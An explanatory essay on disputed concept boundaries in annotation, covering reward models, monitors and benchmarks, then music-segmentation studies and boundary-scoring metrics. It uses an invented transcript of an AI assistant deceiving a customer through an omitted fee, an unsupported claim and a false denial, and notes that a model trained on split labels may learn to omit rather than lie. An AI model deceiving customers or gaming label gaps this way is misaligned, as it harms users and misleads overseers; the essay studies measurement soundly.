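# Training and evaluating AI on concepts whose boundaries people dispute

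## What does it mean for a concept's boundary to be disputed?

In data annotation, people called annotators label text, images, audio or video so that developers can train a machine-learning system on the labels or test it against them. Some labels, such as who is speaking in a video, are close to plain fact, but others, such as "harmful", "toxic" or "deceptive", require judgment. Annotators often must also mark where a label starts to apply, such as the message at which a conversation turns abusive. A boundary is the point where one label stops applying and another starts, and a label's onset is the first point in a transcript where it applies. A boundary is disputed when informed annotators who have read the same material carefully put it in different places or deny that it exists.

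In an invented transcript, an AI assistant sells a customer a savings product over ten turns. It leaves out a fee at turn 3, claims without evidence at turn 5 that most customers are happy with the product, and falsely denies at turn 7 that there is an exit charge. Five readers look for the turn where deception begins. One marks turn 3, two mark turn 5 and one marks turn 7. The last marks nothing, reasoning that deception requires an intention to mislead and nobody has shown that the assistant had one. If readers who mark an early turn also count the later acts as deceptive, one of the five thinks deception has begun by turn 3, three think so by turn 5, and four think so from turn 7 onward.

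A developer who wants a single answer can easily choose turn 5, which gets the most votes, is the first turn by which a majority sees deception, and is the average of the four numbers. All three methods would still give turn 5 if the last reader had not taken part.

### What developers do with the labels

A reward model learns from human judgments to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. Annotators (or a language model standing in for them) compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and sets the probability that response a beats response b at σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any difference to a number between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the scores to minimize −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) across the dataset. The standard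 recipe reads the score only at the last token of the response, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, so the whole response gets one number, regardless of where in the text a problem began.

The formula assumes one right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as giving each item a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. Suppose three out of five annotators prefer response a. The difference in scores that best fits this vote is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, whether all five wavered between near equals or two firm camps disagreed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that when annotators want different things, pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the mix of preferences behind them, and recovering it takes rankings of three or more responses. In practice, the scores may not even show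 that the vote was close. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the responses in disputed pairs about as far apart as those in pairs on which annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label.

A monitor reads a model's output or actions and can flag or stop them. It can be a classifier trained on passages that annotators marked as harmful or harmless, with a chosen probability above which it raises an alarm, or a language model prompted with a written definition of harm. Either way, someone decides what counts as harm before the monitor is used, and that decision may not suit other settings. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "You are awful at this", which can be toxic in an online game but fall outside a hate-speech policy because it attacks no protected group. Casanova et al. tested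 nine language models as annotators, a job close to that of a prompted monitor, on five datasets that each defined toxicity or hate speech differently. When given a definition that did not suit the dataset, the models shifted their labels to follow it and remained about as confident as before. A monitor's high confidence therefore doesn't show that it is using the definition its owners intended.

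A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key, and the key usually comes from adjudication, which replaces conflicting labels with a single one. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people labelled the same 100 moral dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 (a measure of agreement among a group of annotators, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement). They agreed much less on which action to take, with a kappa of only 0.32 to 0.36. Majority vote settled the conflicts in both cases, and a key made this way doesn't show which answers the annotators disagreed on more. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating the harms of AI systems, keeps a harm label when at least half the annotators chose it. If no label meets that threshold, it keeps the most popular one, so a harm can be recorded even when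 most annotators didn't choose it.

Machine-learning researchers call the labels they assume to be correct the "ground truth". *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and argues that the field mostly treats disagreement as noise around that truth. But three of the ten researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) said they thought some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, though they still needed a single "gold" label for the next step in their project.

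### Why annotators differ

Some differences are slips, as when a tired annotator overlooks the missing fee at turn 3 and marks turn 5, but would move the mark on a second look. Harvey and colleagues use "error" only for cases like this, where the annotator did not follow the instructions. The remedies are feedback, retraining, or dropping the annotator's labels.

Disagreement caused by missing information looks the same in a spreadsheet but needs a different remedy. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a message containing a reclaimed slur. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the message alone may not show. Similarly, in the savings transcript, the omission at turn 3 would look milder if the customer had received a full list of fees the day before. Two careful readers who guess differently about this will mark different turns. To settle it,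 they need to know whether the customer received the list, which they can't learn by rereading the transcript.

Unclear instructions are a third cause of disagreement. An annotator can label "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" as a place or an organisation unless the guidelines specify which to use for governments. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) traced the causes of a sample of disagreements over labels for names of people, places and organisations. In one English comparison, 80 per cent came from changes in the guidelines and about 10 per cent from annotator error, while in another of the paper's comparisons error accounted for 67 per cent.

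Annotators may also accept the same account of a concept but place its boundary differently. For example, two readers may understand the instructions, have all the facts, and agree that a sales claim is deceptive when it goes too far beyond the evidence. One thinks "most customers are happy" goes too far, while the other considers it ordinary sales talk and doesn't see deception until turn 7.

People can also divide the material into units of different sizes. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Witnesses and lawyers kept interrupting each other, and the team could not decide whether an exchange in which the same insinuation came up three times was one instance or three. They chose the larger unit because it raised agreement. As a result, their counts left out repetition, though hearing a thing said five times affects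 a listener more than hearing it once. Two readers of the savings transcript could likewise agree on every fact while one recorded three deceptive acts and the other recorded one deceptive pitch running from turn 3 to the end.

Finally, annotators can understand the concept itself differently. The reader who marks nothing has not overlooked any turn and may agree with the others about how bad each statement was, but disagrees with them about what deception is.

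More care removes disagreements caused by slips, and more context or better instructions remove a good part of the rest, though how much depends on the task. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments in context, reviewed and sorted their own disagreements. At first they had given exactly the same answer on between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside differing answers that they accepted as both correct at once, the figure was at least 72 per cent for every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, meaning that they stood by their own answer but granted that the other one rested on a valid reading. The exact shares are uncertain because the sorting relied on annotators admitting their mistakes, but the disagreement that remained is hard to attribute to carelessness.

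Mistaking one cause of disagreement for another can lead to bad decisions. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated widespread low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, though the task was more likely at fault. For subjective labels, Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions and a refined set of categories, but these can raise agreement without settling the dispute. A guideline that says "omissions do not count as deception" will move the earliest mark in the savings transcript from turn 3 to turn 5, but the reader who made that mark may still think the omission deceptive. Agreement has gone up because the annotators were told what to write, and Harvey and colleagues themselves insist that agreement does not show that labels capture the concept.

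### Vague edges and contested cores

Philosophers have two separate accounts of why careful people might keep disagreeing about where a concept applies. The older one concerns vagueness. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, which give rise to the paradox of the heap, known since antiquity. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a version with numbers. A one-day-old human being is a child. If a human being is a child at n days old, it is still a child at n + 1 days. It follows that a person who is 36,500 days old, about a hundred years, is a child. The first premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the second premise must be false. In classical logic, this means that childhood ends on a particular day, which hardly anyone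 can believe.

Some borderline cases can be settled with a better test. A mother who cannot tell by eye whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases relative and contrasts them with absolute ones, which no inquiry could settle. The borderline zone also has unclear edges. Twilight lies between day and night, for example, but nobody can say exactly when it starts. The disputed region of a transcript, which runs from the earliest to the latest position that informed annotators defend, has unclear edges too. In the savings transcript it runs from turn 3 to turn 7, but a sixth reader could extend it.

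When a concept is vague, a group's answers tend to split on borderline cases and agree on clear ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* says that borderline cases give rise to "competing verdicts and ambivalent judgments". It models the word "tall" by supposing that the height a man must exceed varies around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. If each annotator has one such threshold, about 16 per cent will call a man of 175 centimetres tall, half will say so at 180, and 84 per cent at 185. Almost all will agree that a man of 150 centimetres is not tall and that a man of 210 is.

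The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the other account in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He observed that people who argue about whether a picture is painted in oils agree on what would make the claim true, but people who argue about whether it is a work of art may not. To explain how such a dispute could be more than confusion, he imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or referees, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each has supporters who call it the true champion and can point to real merits, but no general principle ranks speed against direction. On his account, people dispute democracy in a similar way. Some put the power to remove a government first, others equal access to office, and others continuous participation by citizens.

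Gallie set strict conditions for calling a concept contested. The concept must refer to a valued achievement that has several parts, which people can rank differently, and that can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party must know that others dispute its use of the concept and have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie added two requirements to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones. All parties must trace the concept back to a common exemplar, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

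The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes contested concepts from vague ones by where the doubt or disagreement lies. Some shades between blue and green are hard to classify, but the doubt stays at the border. In *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, Waldron points out that people disagree about the central cases of democracy: some consider the United States the very model of a democracy, while others consider it a poor example because it does too little to empower its worst-off members. A concept can be both contested and vague, and Gallie thought contested concepts were persistently vague. Waldron also warns that "essentially contested" has become a loose way of saying "hotly contested". He found it applied to more than forty terms in law reviews, including bankruptcy, motherhood and harm.

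Harm and deception do not meet Gallie's original conditions, because they are terms of blame and people who dispute them are not competing to continue an admired tradition. But one of his reasons for requiring that a concept express value still applies. He argued that people have little reason to fight over how a concept's features are arranged when the classification only describes, but that they do when it serves moral persuasion. Blame gives them as much reason as praise does, so deception can be contested in the looser sense that matters for annotation, in which people hold rival accounts of its core and back them with reasons.

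Turn 7, a flat denial of a charge that exists, shows the difference. Four of the five readers consider it about as clear a case of deception as a sales conversation could offer. The fifth considers it a false statement but not yet deception. They disagree about a central case, and no threshold on a shared scale will reconcile them. The gap between turn 5 and turn 7 is harder to interpret. It may reflect vagueness, if the readers set different thresholds for how much evidence a claim needs. Or the reader who chose turn 7 may hold that only a falsehood can deceive, which is a rival account of the concept. The turn numbers are the same in both cases, so an annotation project that records positions without reasons cannot distinguish them.

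Gallie raised the objection to his own view that the parties may be using one word for two concepts and need only notice it. If the fifth reader means "intentional deceit" and the others mean "misleading conduct", two labels would end the dispute, just as one can clear up "child" by saying whether it means somebody's offspring or a young person. The dispute would continue if both sides then claimed that their own label should decide whether the assistant loses reward or sets off an alarm. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want AI evaluators to have that argument openly and early, by separating debate over a concept's definition from debate over the guidelines, classifiers and voting rules that measure it. A better guideline may well get the readers at turns 5 and 7 to agree, but the fifth reader could follow it too and still think it measures the wrong thing.

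## What did music researchers find when several listeners marked the same boundaries?

Most songs divide into sections such as an introduction, verses and choruses, and music researchers build programs that find where each section starts. These programs help people skip to a chorus or time stage lighting to a change in the music. To train and test the programs, researchers ask people to listen to recordings and mark the boundaries.

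Annotators disagree about where sections of music begin, even though several common causes of disagreement are weaker here than in judgments about harm or deception. They can replay the whole recording when unsure, and they usually have musical training and written guidelines. They also have little reason to prefer one answer, since not much depends on whether a verse starts at 0:46 or 0:50.

### Two listeners, two scales

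*Design and Creation of a Large-Scale Database of Structural Annotations* (Smith, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2011) describes SALAMI, a collection of over 2,400 annotations of nearly 1,400 recordings. The recordings include pop, jazz, classical and non-Western music, as well as live concerts. Eight graduate students in music theory or composition marked the boundaries, and two of them worked independently on each of 1,048 recordings. They typically spent 15 to 20 minutes on a recording, long enough to hear an average song at least three times.

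Each annotator divided a recording twice, once into large sections (about 11 on average) and once into short phrases (about 38). The team used guidelines to steer annotators towards a similar level of detail, and added rules as problems came up. One rule was to prefer placing a boundary on the first beat of a bar, even if the melody starts a few notes earlier. Some of the agreement between annotators in SALAMI therefore comes from these shared conventions.

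Smith and colleagues compared 974 pairs of annotations, counting two boundaries as a match if they were within 0.5 or 3 seconds of each other. They scored each pair by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of one listener's boundaries that match the other's) and recall (the share of the other listener's boundaries that match the first's).

| Boundaries compared | F-measure within 0.5 s | F-measure within 3 s |
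|---|---|---|
| Both listeners' large scale | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Both listeners' small scale | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| One listener's large scale, the other's small scale | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Best match among the four pairings | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Most of the drop from 0.77 to 0.44 comes from the difference in how many boundaries the listeners marked. If one listener marks 11 boundaries, the other marks 38, and all 11 coincide with one of the 38, the two analyses are fully compatible. But only 29 per cent of the second listener's marks have a match, so the F-measure is 0.45. The scores in the last row are higher partly because taking the best of four comparisons can never lower a score. But some listeners really had described the same structure at different scales. In *Evaluating Hierarchical Structure in Music Annotations*, McFee, Nieto and colleagues (2017) found a SALAMI recording on which one annotator's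 large sections were almost identical to the other's small ones. The two analyses were broadly consistent but agreed poorly when compared scale by scale.

Stricter instructions can raise agreement. Smith and colleagues cite a team that defined a section as a block that sounds acceptable alone or on a loop and is comparable to the other blocks. Its annotators agreed with an F-measure of 0.91 on a test set of only 20 songs, counting boundaries within 0.75 seconds of each other as matches. A listener might still think the definition picks out the wrong blocks.

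Differences between guidelines seem to affect exactly where listeners place a boundary more than which changes they mark. For 97 recordings, Smith and colleagues compared SALAMI's large-scale boundaries with those of an earlier project that had its own rules. When boundaries within 3 seconds of each other counted as matches, the F-measure was 0.75, almost the same as between two SALAMI annotators. When they had to be within half a second, it was 0.57, compared with 0.69 between SALAMI annotators.

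### Five listeners, and then a crowd

With only two annotators, nobody can tell whether one of them is unusual. For *Systematic Exploration of Computational Music Structure Research* (2016), Nieto and Bello therefore collected five annotations for each of 50 tracks, in a dataset called SPAM. The annotators were music students with an average of 15 years of training, and they followed SALAMI's guidelines.

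Boundary-finding programs scored statistically significantly differently depending on which annotator's boundaries they were judged against. One program came first when judged against four of the annotators but second when judged against the fifth. Nieto and Bello conclude that several sets of boundaries can be valid and that a single "ground-truth" can mislead.

Listeners probably differ less on ordinary music than they do on the tracks in SPAM. Nieto and Bello ran their programs on 2,173 tracks and chose the 45 with the worst scores, plus the five with the best. They scored the programs against existing human annotations, so a track could get a low score because the music was ambiguous or because its original annotator had an unusual view.

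In *Re-visiting the Music Segmentation Problem with Crowdsourcing* (2017), Wang, Mysore and Dubnov used fewer songs and far more listeners. They cut four Beatles songs and four songs from SALAMI into 20-second clips, each overlapping the next by 10 seconds, and recruited paid listeners through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. The instructions used no musical terms and asked people to listen for one part of a song changing to another. After hearing a full clip, each person marked the strongest change or reported that there was none.

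At least 53 people marked boundaries in each song. Most heard only some of its clips, and between 6 and 14 people marked all of them. To check quality, the researchers included clips from another song in which they had marked reasonable boundaries themselves, sometimes more than one per clip. They rejected anyone whose marks were on average 3 seconds or more from the nearest of those boundaries. This removed 11 people from the Beatles group and 41 from the SALAMI group, leaving 61 in each. The results therefore describe people who heard boundaries roughly as the researchers did, and may overstate agreement among listeners in general.

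Two people counted as agreeing on a clip if their marks were within 3 seconds of each other or if neither heard a change. Average agreement was between 71 and 76 per cent for seven of the songs and 65 per cent for the eighth, "Here, There and Everywhere". The standard deviations were large, between 26 and 31 percentage points. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that agreement varied widely between moments in a song, although a few listeners disagreeing with the rest on each clip would also widen the spread. An average of 70 per cent can therefore include some boundaries that almost everyone hears and others that split the listeners.

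The Beatles' "Help!" has a boundary of the second sort. The expert annotation puts it at about 0:50, where the words of the second verse begin. The crowd's marks ranged from 0:46 to 0:50, over the sung line that leads into the verse. Wang and colleagues argue that this line is a transition between two sections, so the boundary is a region that a single time stamp cannot describe properly. A listener who marks 0:46 has heard the same change as the expert, but that mark falls outside a 3-second window.

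When Wang and colleagues combined the crowd's marks and kept the peaks, they recovered most of the experts' boundaries, but also found many that the experts had not marked. The extra ones may be real but weaker boundaries, or the short clips may have encouraged people to find a change in each one. *Listening as a Creative Act* (Smith, Schankler and Chew, 2014) supports the first explanation for at least some of them. It reports an earlier experiment in which listeners rated boundaries as more noticeable, on average, when more listeners had marked them. The share of people who mark a boundary can therefore carry information about the music that a majority vote would discard.

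### What expertise changes

Musical training makes some difference, but less than might be expected. In *Comparing Audio Boundary Annotation of Vocal Polyphony*, Visscher and Wiering (2024) tested listeners on eight vocal works from around 1600, in which overlapping voices often hide the boundaries. The 8 experts averaged 30 years of musical training and 27 years of experience with Renaissance music, while the 13 non-experts averaged 3 years of training and had no experience with Renaissance music. Participants listened without a score and tapped a researcher's hand at each boundary, with a longer tap for a stronger one. They could not correct a tap afterwards.

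Visscher and Wiering combined the taps of each group and counted boundaries as matching if they fell within a window of eight quarter notes, or roughly 3 seconds. Eighty-one per cent of the non-experts' boundaries matched an expert one, and the non-experts found 90 per cent of the experts' boundaries. The non-experts heard mostly the same structure but divided it slightly more finely. The figures fell to 65 and 72 per cent with a window of two quarter notes, so the groups agreed less about exact positions.

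Visscher and Wiering also compared the experts with a music analyst who worked from the score. He marked fewer and larger sections, and his F-measure against the experts was 0.80, lower than the non-experts' 0.85. One analyst is too few for a general conclusion, but his result suggests that people's approach to a task can matter as much as their expertise.

A larger study also found only a small effect of training. For *What Determines the Perception of Segmentation in Contemporary Music?*, Phillips, Stewart and colleagues (2020) asked 259 people at a live performance of György Ligeti's piano piece "Fanfares" to tap their phones whenever a section ended. The listeners agreed strongly at obvious changes, such as when one of the pianist's hands rested or the volume or pitch shifted. People familiar with contemporary music used a wider range of cues.

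Attention can also affect the structure a listener hears. For *The role of attention in the perception of music structure*, Smith, Chew and Pearce (2014) composed passages that could be grouped in two ways, depending on which musical feature the listener followed. A task that first drew listeners' attention to one feature could change which grouping they preferred. The listeners' training had no significant effect on that result, although it mattered a good deal in two other tests in the same study.

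Experts may notice cues that other people miss and place boundaries more consistently, so hiring them helps with some problems. But two experts who follow different features can still hear different structures.

### Whether, where and at what scale

To find out why listeners disagree, Smith, Schankler and Chew compared two people's analyses of three improvised keyboard duets between a musician and a computer program. One listener was the musician, and the other had not taken part in the performances. Each annotated the pieces alone and wrote down his reasons, and then they discussed their differences. The two listeners were also the study's main authors, and they chose the music because they were likely to disagree about it. The study can therefore show why they made particular marks, but not how common each cause of disagreement is.

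Sometimes the listeners disagreed about whether a boundary existed. In the third duet, the outside listener marked new sections after two pauses. The musician heard the theme continue across both pauses and marked neither. In the savings transcript, the reader who marks nothing similarly disagrees with the other four, since all five have read the same false denial at turn 7. But while a listener who leaves out a boundary may find the change too slight, and could show this by rating it as weak, this reader's objection is about intention, which a strength rating would not capture.

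At other times they agreed that the music had changed but disagreed about where. In the second duet, the musician marked a new section at 4:17, when a new theme enters, while the outside listener marked 4:10, when the music jumps to a different range of pitch. In the first duet, the musician waited for completely new material, while the outside listener started the section earlier, at a phrase that seemed to prepare for it. The four readers who see deception in the savings transcript disagree in the same way. The cues at turns 3, 5 and 7 are easy to identify, but none of them shows how much is needed before deception begins.

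They also disagreed about scale. The musician heard two ideas in the first ten seconds of the third duet, and the outside listener heard one. When the second idea came back on its own, the outside listener did not recognise it, because he had never treated it as a separate unit. Readers of the savings transcript could differ in the same way. One might record a single deceptive pitch from turn 3, and another might record three separate acts. An evaluator who compares only the starting points would match one of the three acts and get an F-measure of 0.5, even if the readers agree on every fact. The first reader may also pay less attention to whether the denial at turn 7 was worse than what came before.

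Smith, Schankler and Chew found that most of the differences arose because the two listeners paid attention to different features of the music. They traced this to differences in what each listener expected, what he treated as a basic unit and what he knew about the performance. For example, the musician heard a connection partly because he remembered deliberately turning a theme upside down. The outside listener had the complete recording but did not notice the connection until someone pointed it out.

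McFee and colleagues found signs of the same cause in a much larger sample. Pairs of SALAMI annotators whose analyses followed different acoustic features, such as rhythm or harmony, tended to agree less, with a correlation of −0.61. In SPAM the correlation was weaker, at −0.32. On one tango recording, one annotator's sections followed changes in rhythm and instruments, while the other's followed melodies and harmonies that continued through those changes. McFee and colleagues noted that a similar split over a jazz recording did not make either annotator more accurate.

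Some of the variation arises because a listener's own judgments can change. Smith, Schankler and Chew cite experiments in which listeners disagreed with their own earlier marks, and one in which listeners who heard a piece repeatedly paid more attention to longer repetitions. Unless the same person annotates a piece more than once, researchers can't tell whether two listeners hold different stable views or one listener's view changes between hearings. Asking listeners for their reasons helps, but their answers aren't always reliable. Phillips and colleagues found that listeners were not always aware of how they had decided where a section ended.

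### Recording every defensible position

Many music researchers still reduce listeners' differences to one answer. *A music structure analysis method based on beat feature* keeps only the first annotator's version of each SALAMI song, to reduce ambiguity and make the model more accurate. This makes the training data consistent but discards the second annotator's view. In *Supervised Learning for Game Music Segmentation* (2026), two annotators check each other's work and settle differing boundaries by consensus, which still leaves a single position for each boundary.

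*TimeCues Studio* (Caduri and Goldberg, 2026) presents annotation software that lets a person attach several positions to one boundary. A sung phrase, for instance, might start at the singer's breath, the first consonant or the first vowel. All three can be correct even if the moments between them are not. The software counts a program's prediction as a hit if it is close enough to any marked position. Annotators can also mark a boundary as critical or optional, which records its importance separately from its position.

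Caduri and four collaborators used the software to annotate 109 tracks of electronic dance music. They often found that a boundary could fall at either the last bar of one section or the first bar of the next, and they recorded every position they considered defensible. They marked about 20 per cent of boundaries as optional. But they do not report how often they recorded several positions for one boundary, or whether doing so improved agreement between annotators. The case study therefore shows that the method is practical, but does not yet show that it produces better data.

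People who disagree about a boundary may choose points throughout a region or only a few separate positions within it. In "Help!", listeners marked points throughout a four-second transition. In the savings transcript, readers defend turns 3, 5 and 7, but no one defends turn 4 or 6. A label that treated every turn in the disputed region as equally reasonable would therefore include answers that no reader gave. Averaging can cause the same problem because the midpoint between turns 3 and 5 is turn 4.

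Each annotator lists the positions that he or she finds defensible, and may leave out one that another annotator would defend. The software stores each annotator's work separately, so a team can compare the lists. It also shows the team's administrator which tracks have the most disagreement, so that the administrator can combine the versions of each track into one reviewed annotation. If the administrator removes a minority position while doing this, the final data will show less disagreement than the listeners had. Listing several positions for a boundary also fails to represent an annotator who thinks there is no boundary, unless the project records that answer too.

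### Where the comparison fails

Music researchers can often keep two differing analyses of a song, because an annotator who marks a chorus four seconds late harms nobody. Nieto, Mysore and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-Based Music Structure Analysis*, suggest that some programs could offer several versions of a song's structure and let the user choose. A monitor on the savings conversation, however, has to either let the assistant continue or step in. If it waits until turn 7, the customer may already have agreed to buy because of what the assistant said at turns 3 and 5.

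A transcript is also less complete evidence of deception than a recording is of musical structure. A listener can find most choruses from the recording alone, and the musician's private knowledge of his own improvisation was a special case. Judging deception often depends heavily on facts outside the transcript.

A recording also doesn't change after annotators label it, so their level of agreement remains a fair description of it, even though composers sometimes obscure boundaries. Visscher and Wiering describe playing with listeners' expectations of an ending as an important part of the art. By contrast, an AI model trained against annotators' labels goes on to produce new text, and training favours whatever those labels penalise least. If annotators reliably catch false denials but split over omissions, the model may learn to leave things out instead of lying about them. Disputed cases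 would then become more common than in the transcripts the annotators first labelled.

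## How is a predicted boundary scored when the annotators differ?

Researchers usually score a program's predicted boundaries by comparing them with one annotator's marks and counting how many fall close to a mark. When annotators differ, the score depends on whose marks the researchers use and how much distance they allow.

### Counting hits

The tolerance window is the distance within which a predicted boundary counts as matching an annotated one. A 3-second window extends 3 seconds to each side of a mark. Suppose a program predicts e boundaries, an annotator marked a, and h of the predictions match. The standard scores, often called hit rates, are then:

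- precision: P = h / e
- recall: R = h / a
- F-measure: F = 2PR / (P + R), which simplifies to 2h / (e + a)

The F-measure stays near the lower of precision and recall. If there are ten boundaries and a program predicts just one of them correctly, with no other predictions, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but the F-measure is 0.18.

The scorer has to match predictions to annotated boundaries before counting hits. Marmoret, Cohen and Bimbot (2023), in *Barwise Music Structure Analysis with the Correlation Block-Matching Segmentation Algorithm*, follow the usual rule that each predicted boundary can pair with at most one annotated boundary, and vice versa. If an annotator marks 51 seconds and a program predicts 50 and 52, both fall within a 3-second window, but only one counts as a hit, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. Without this rule,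 a program could place several marks around every likely spot and get credit for all of them.

The choice of pairs can also change the score. Suppose the annotator marks boundaries at 12 and 15 seconds, the program predicts 10 and 13, and the window is 3 seconds. A scorer who starts with the closest pair matches the prediction at 13 to the annotation at 12, which leaves 10 and 15 too far apart to match, and the F-measure is 0.5. Matching 10 to 12 and 13 to 15 gives two hits and an F-measure of 1. The scorer should therefore use the set of pairs with the most hits.

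### Half a second or three seconds

Music researchers mostly use two windows, counting a prediction as a hit if it falls within 0.5 seconds or within 3 seconds of a true boundary. Marmoret and colleagues trace the 3-second window to a 2005 paper by Ong and Herrera, who justified it as roughly the length of a four-beat bar at 80 beats per minute. The 0.5-second window is about the length of a beat and goes back to *A Supervised Approach for Detecting Boundaries in Music Using Difference Features* (Turnbull, Lanckriet and colleagues, 2007).

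A four-beat bar lasts 3 seconds only at 80 beats per minute, so Marmoret and colleagues also measured errors in bars. They moved each annotated boundary to the nearest estimated bar line and allowed their program an error of one bar. This hardly changed its average score. On 100 Japanese pop songs, the F-measure was 0.81 with either method, and on SALAMI it was 0.60 in bars and 0.61 in seconds.

The width of the window matters much more than its unit, because a wide window rewards guessing. In *Perceptual Analysis of the F-Measure for Evaluating Section Boundaries in Music* (2014), Nieto, Farbood and colleagues pointed out that a program can reach perfect recall by marking a boundary every 3 seconds. With a 3-second window on each side, one mark every 6 seconds is enough.

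A wide window makes it harder to tell skill from luck. Suppose a program marks a boundary every six seconds in a four-minute song, without listening to it. If the song has 11 well-spaced boundaries, the program's 40 predictions find all 11 with the wide window, so its precision is 0.28, its recall is 1 and its F-measure is 0.43. With a half-second window, the same predictions would find only about one boundary in six, and the F-measure would be about 0.07. Marmoret and colleagues ran 485 SALAMI songs through a long-established program that looks for sudden changes in the sound. Its F-measure was 0.54 with the wide window and 0.29 with the narrow one. That is about a quarter better than the program that doesn't listen under the wide window and about four times as good under the narrow one, though the comparison is rough because the songs differ.

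A score is much easier to interpret next to a baseline from guessing. Turnbull and colleagues tested a guess of ten evenly spaced marks per song, which got an F-measure of 0.043 with their half-second window. Their best trained program got 0.378.

The window can also affect which program comes first. MIREX is a contest in which researchers submit music-analysis programs for testing on the same songs. Smith and Chew's 2013 paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the MIREX Structure Segmentation Task*, analysed nine entries from the 2012 contest. The ranking by precision within half a second did not correlate with the ranking by precision within 3 seconds, and the two F-measures did not correlate significantly either. Smith and Chew suggest that finding a boundary roughly and finding it exactly may be "two distinct skills", though nine entries, several of them versions of the same program, are too few to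 show that the skills are unrelated.

### Setting the window from human disagreement

Rodríguez-López and Volk observe in *On the Evaluation of Automatic Segment Boundary Detection* that researchers mostly choose windows by intuition. They argue that, ideally, many listeners would annotate each piece, and the spread of their marks would show how wide the window should be. But the large music collections they surveyed had at most three annotators per piece, and they thought it unrealistic to expect many more soon.

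Three annotators are enough to estimate a typical spread if they mark thousands of boundaries. *FuseAlign* (Vaidya, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds when each word of a transcript starts and ends in a recording, so that people can edit audio by editing text. To test it, three annotators independently marked the start and end of all 8,072 words in 73 clips. The median difference between two annotators' marks was 16.8 milliseconds.

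| Distance allowed | Pairs of marks that agree | Boundaries on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 34.4% | 12.8% |
| 25 ms | 64.1% | 42.9% |
| 50 ms | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| 300 ms | 99.5% | 99.2% |

With a 10-millisecond window, the annotators disagree on two-thirds of pairs, so a program that misses the window may be doing no worse than a person. Vaidya and colleagues therefore dropped that window, though other researchers use it. They report the share of words with errors above 25, 50 and 300 milliseconds, which separates fine precision from outright failure better than a single window could. An error of more than 300 milliseconds is far larger than the disagreement between people, so the program is almost certainly wrong.

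A window chosen this way depends on how the annotators worked. Vaidya and colleagues first held a practice round with feedback so that all three would share one convention for where a word starts. Without it, the marks would probably have spread further, and the wider window would have made the test easier for every program. Careless annotation also widens the window. A single window for a whole dataset also applies the same tolerance to an abrupt change in a song as to the four-second transition in "Help!". A separate window for each boundary would solve this, but three marks are too few to estimate one reliably.

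Researchers who want a single reference also have to combine the marks, which can create boundaries that nobody marked. In most places, annotators put the end of one word and the start of the next at the same moment. Vaidya and colleagues found that taking separate medians of the three end marks and the three start marks created 148 false overlaps between words and 628 gaps that no annotator had marked. To avoid this, they took a majority vote on whether two words touched before calculating where. This works well when almost everyone would accept the vote, but it would overrule a listener with a reasoned objection.

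### Which errors people mind

The F-measure gives equal weight to precision and recall. Nieto and colleagues tested whether listeners do the same. In a preliminary study, two music students compared three programs on 60 songs. When the students agreed on which was best, they chose the program with the highest precision 58.5 per cent of the time and the one with the highest F-measure 14.6 per cent of the time.

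The first of two larger experiments used five one-minute excerpts of pop songs, with a sharp sound marking each boundary. Each excerpt had three versions. One marked all the annotated boundaries, another left out about a third of them, and the last marked all of them but added extra ones, so that about a third of its marks were wrong. The two flawed versions had similar F-measures, 0.78 and 0.79 on average. The 48 participants rated the boundaries from 1 to 5 and gave the complete version the highest ratings, followed by the one with missing boundaries and then the one with extra boundaries.

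The exception was "Tubthumping" by Chumbawamba, where people did not rate the version with missing boundaries above the one with extras. Its chorus repeats the line "I get knocked down", and Nieto and colleagues think some listeners heard each repetition as a possible new section. If so, some boundaries counted as errors because the annotator hadn't marked them would have seemed plausible to those listeners.

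The second experiment used real programs' output on 20 songs. Its 23 participants chose between two versions of the output for a song, one with high precision (0.82 on average, with a recall of 0.56) and one with high recall (0.83, with a precision of 0.54). Both versions had an average F-measure of 0.65. Nieto and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the choices. Precision minus recall predicted which version people chose, but the F-measure (p = 0.992) and the absolute size of the gap between precision and recall did not, so it mattered that precision was the higher of the two.

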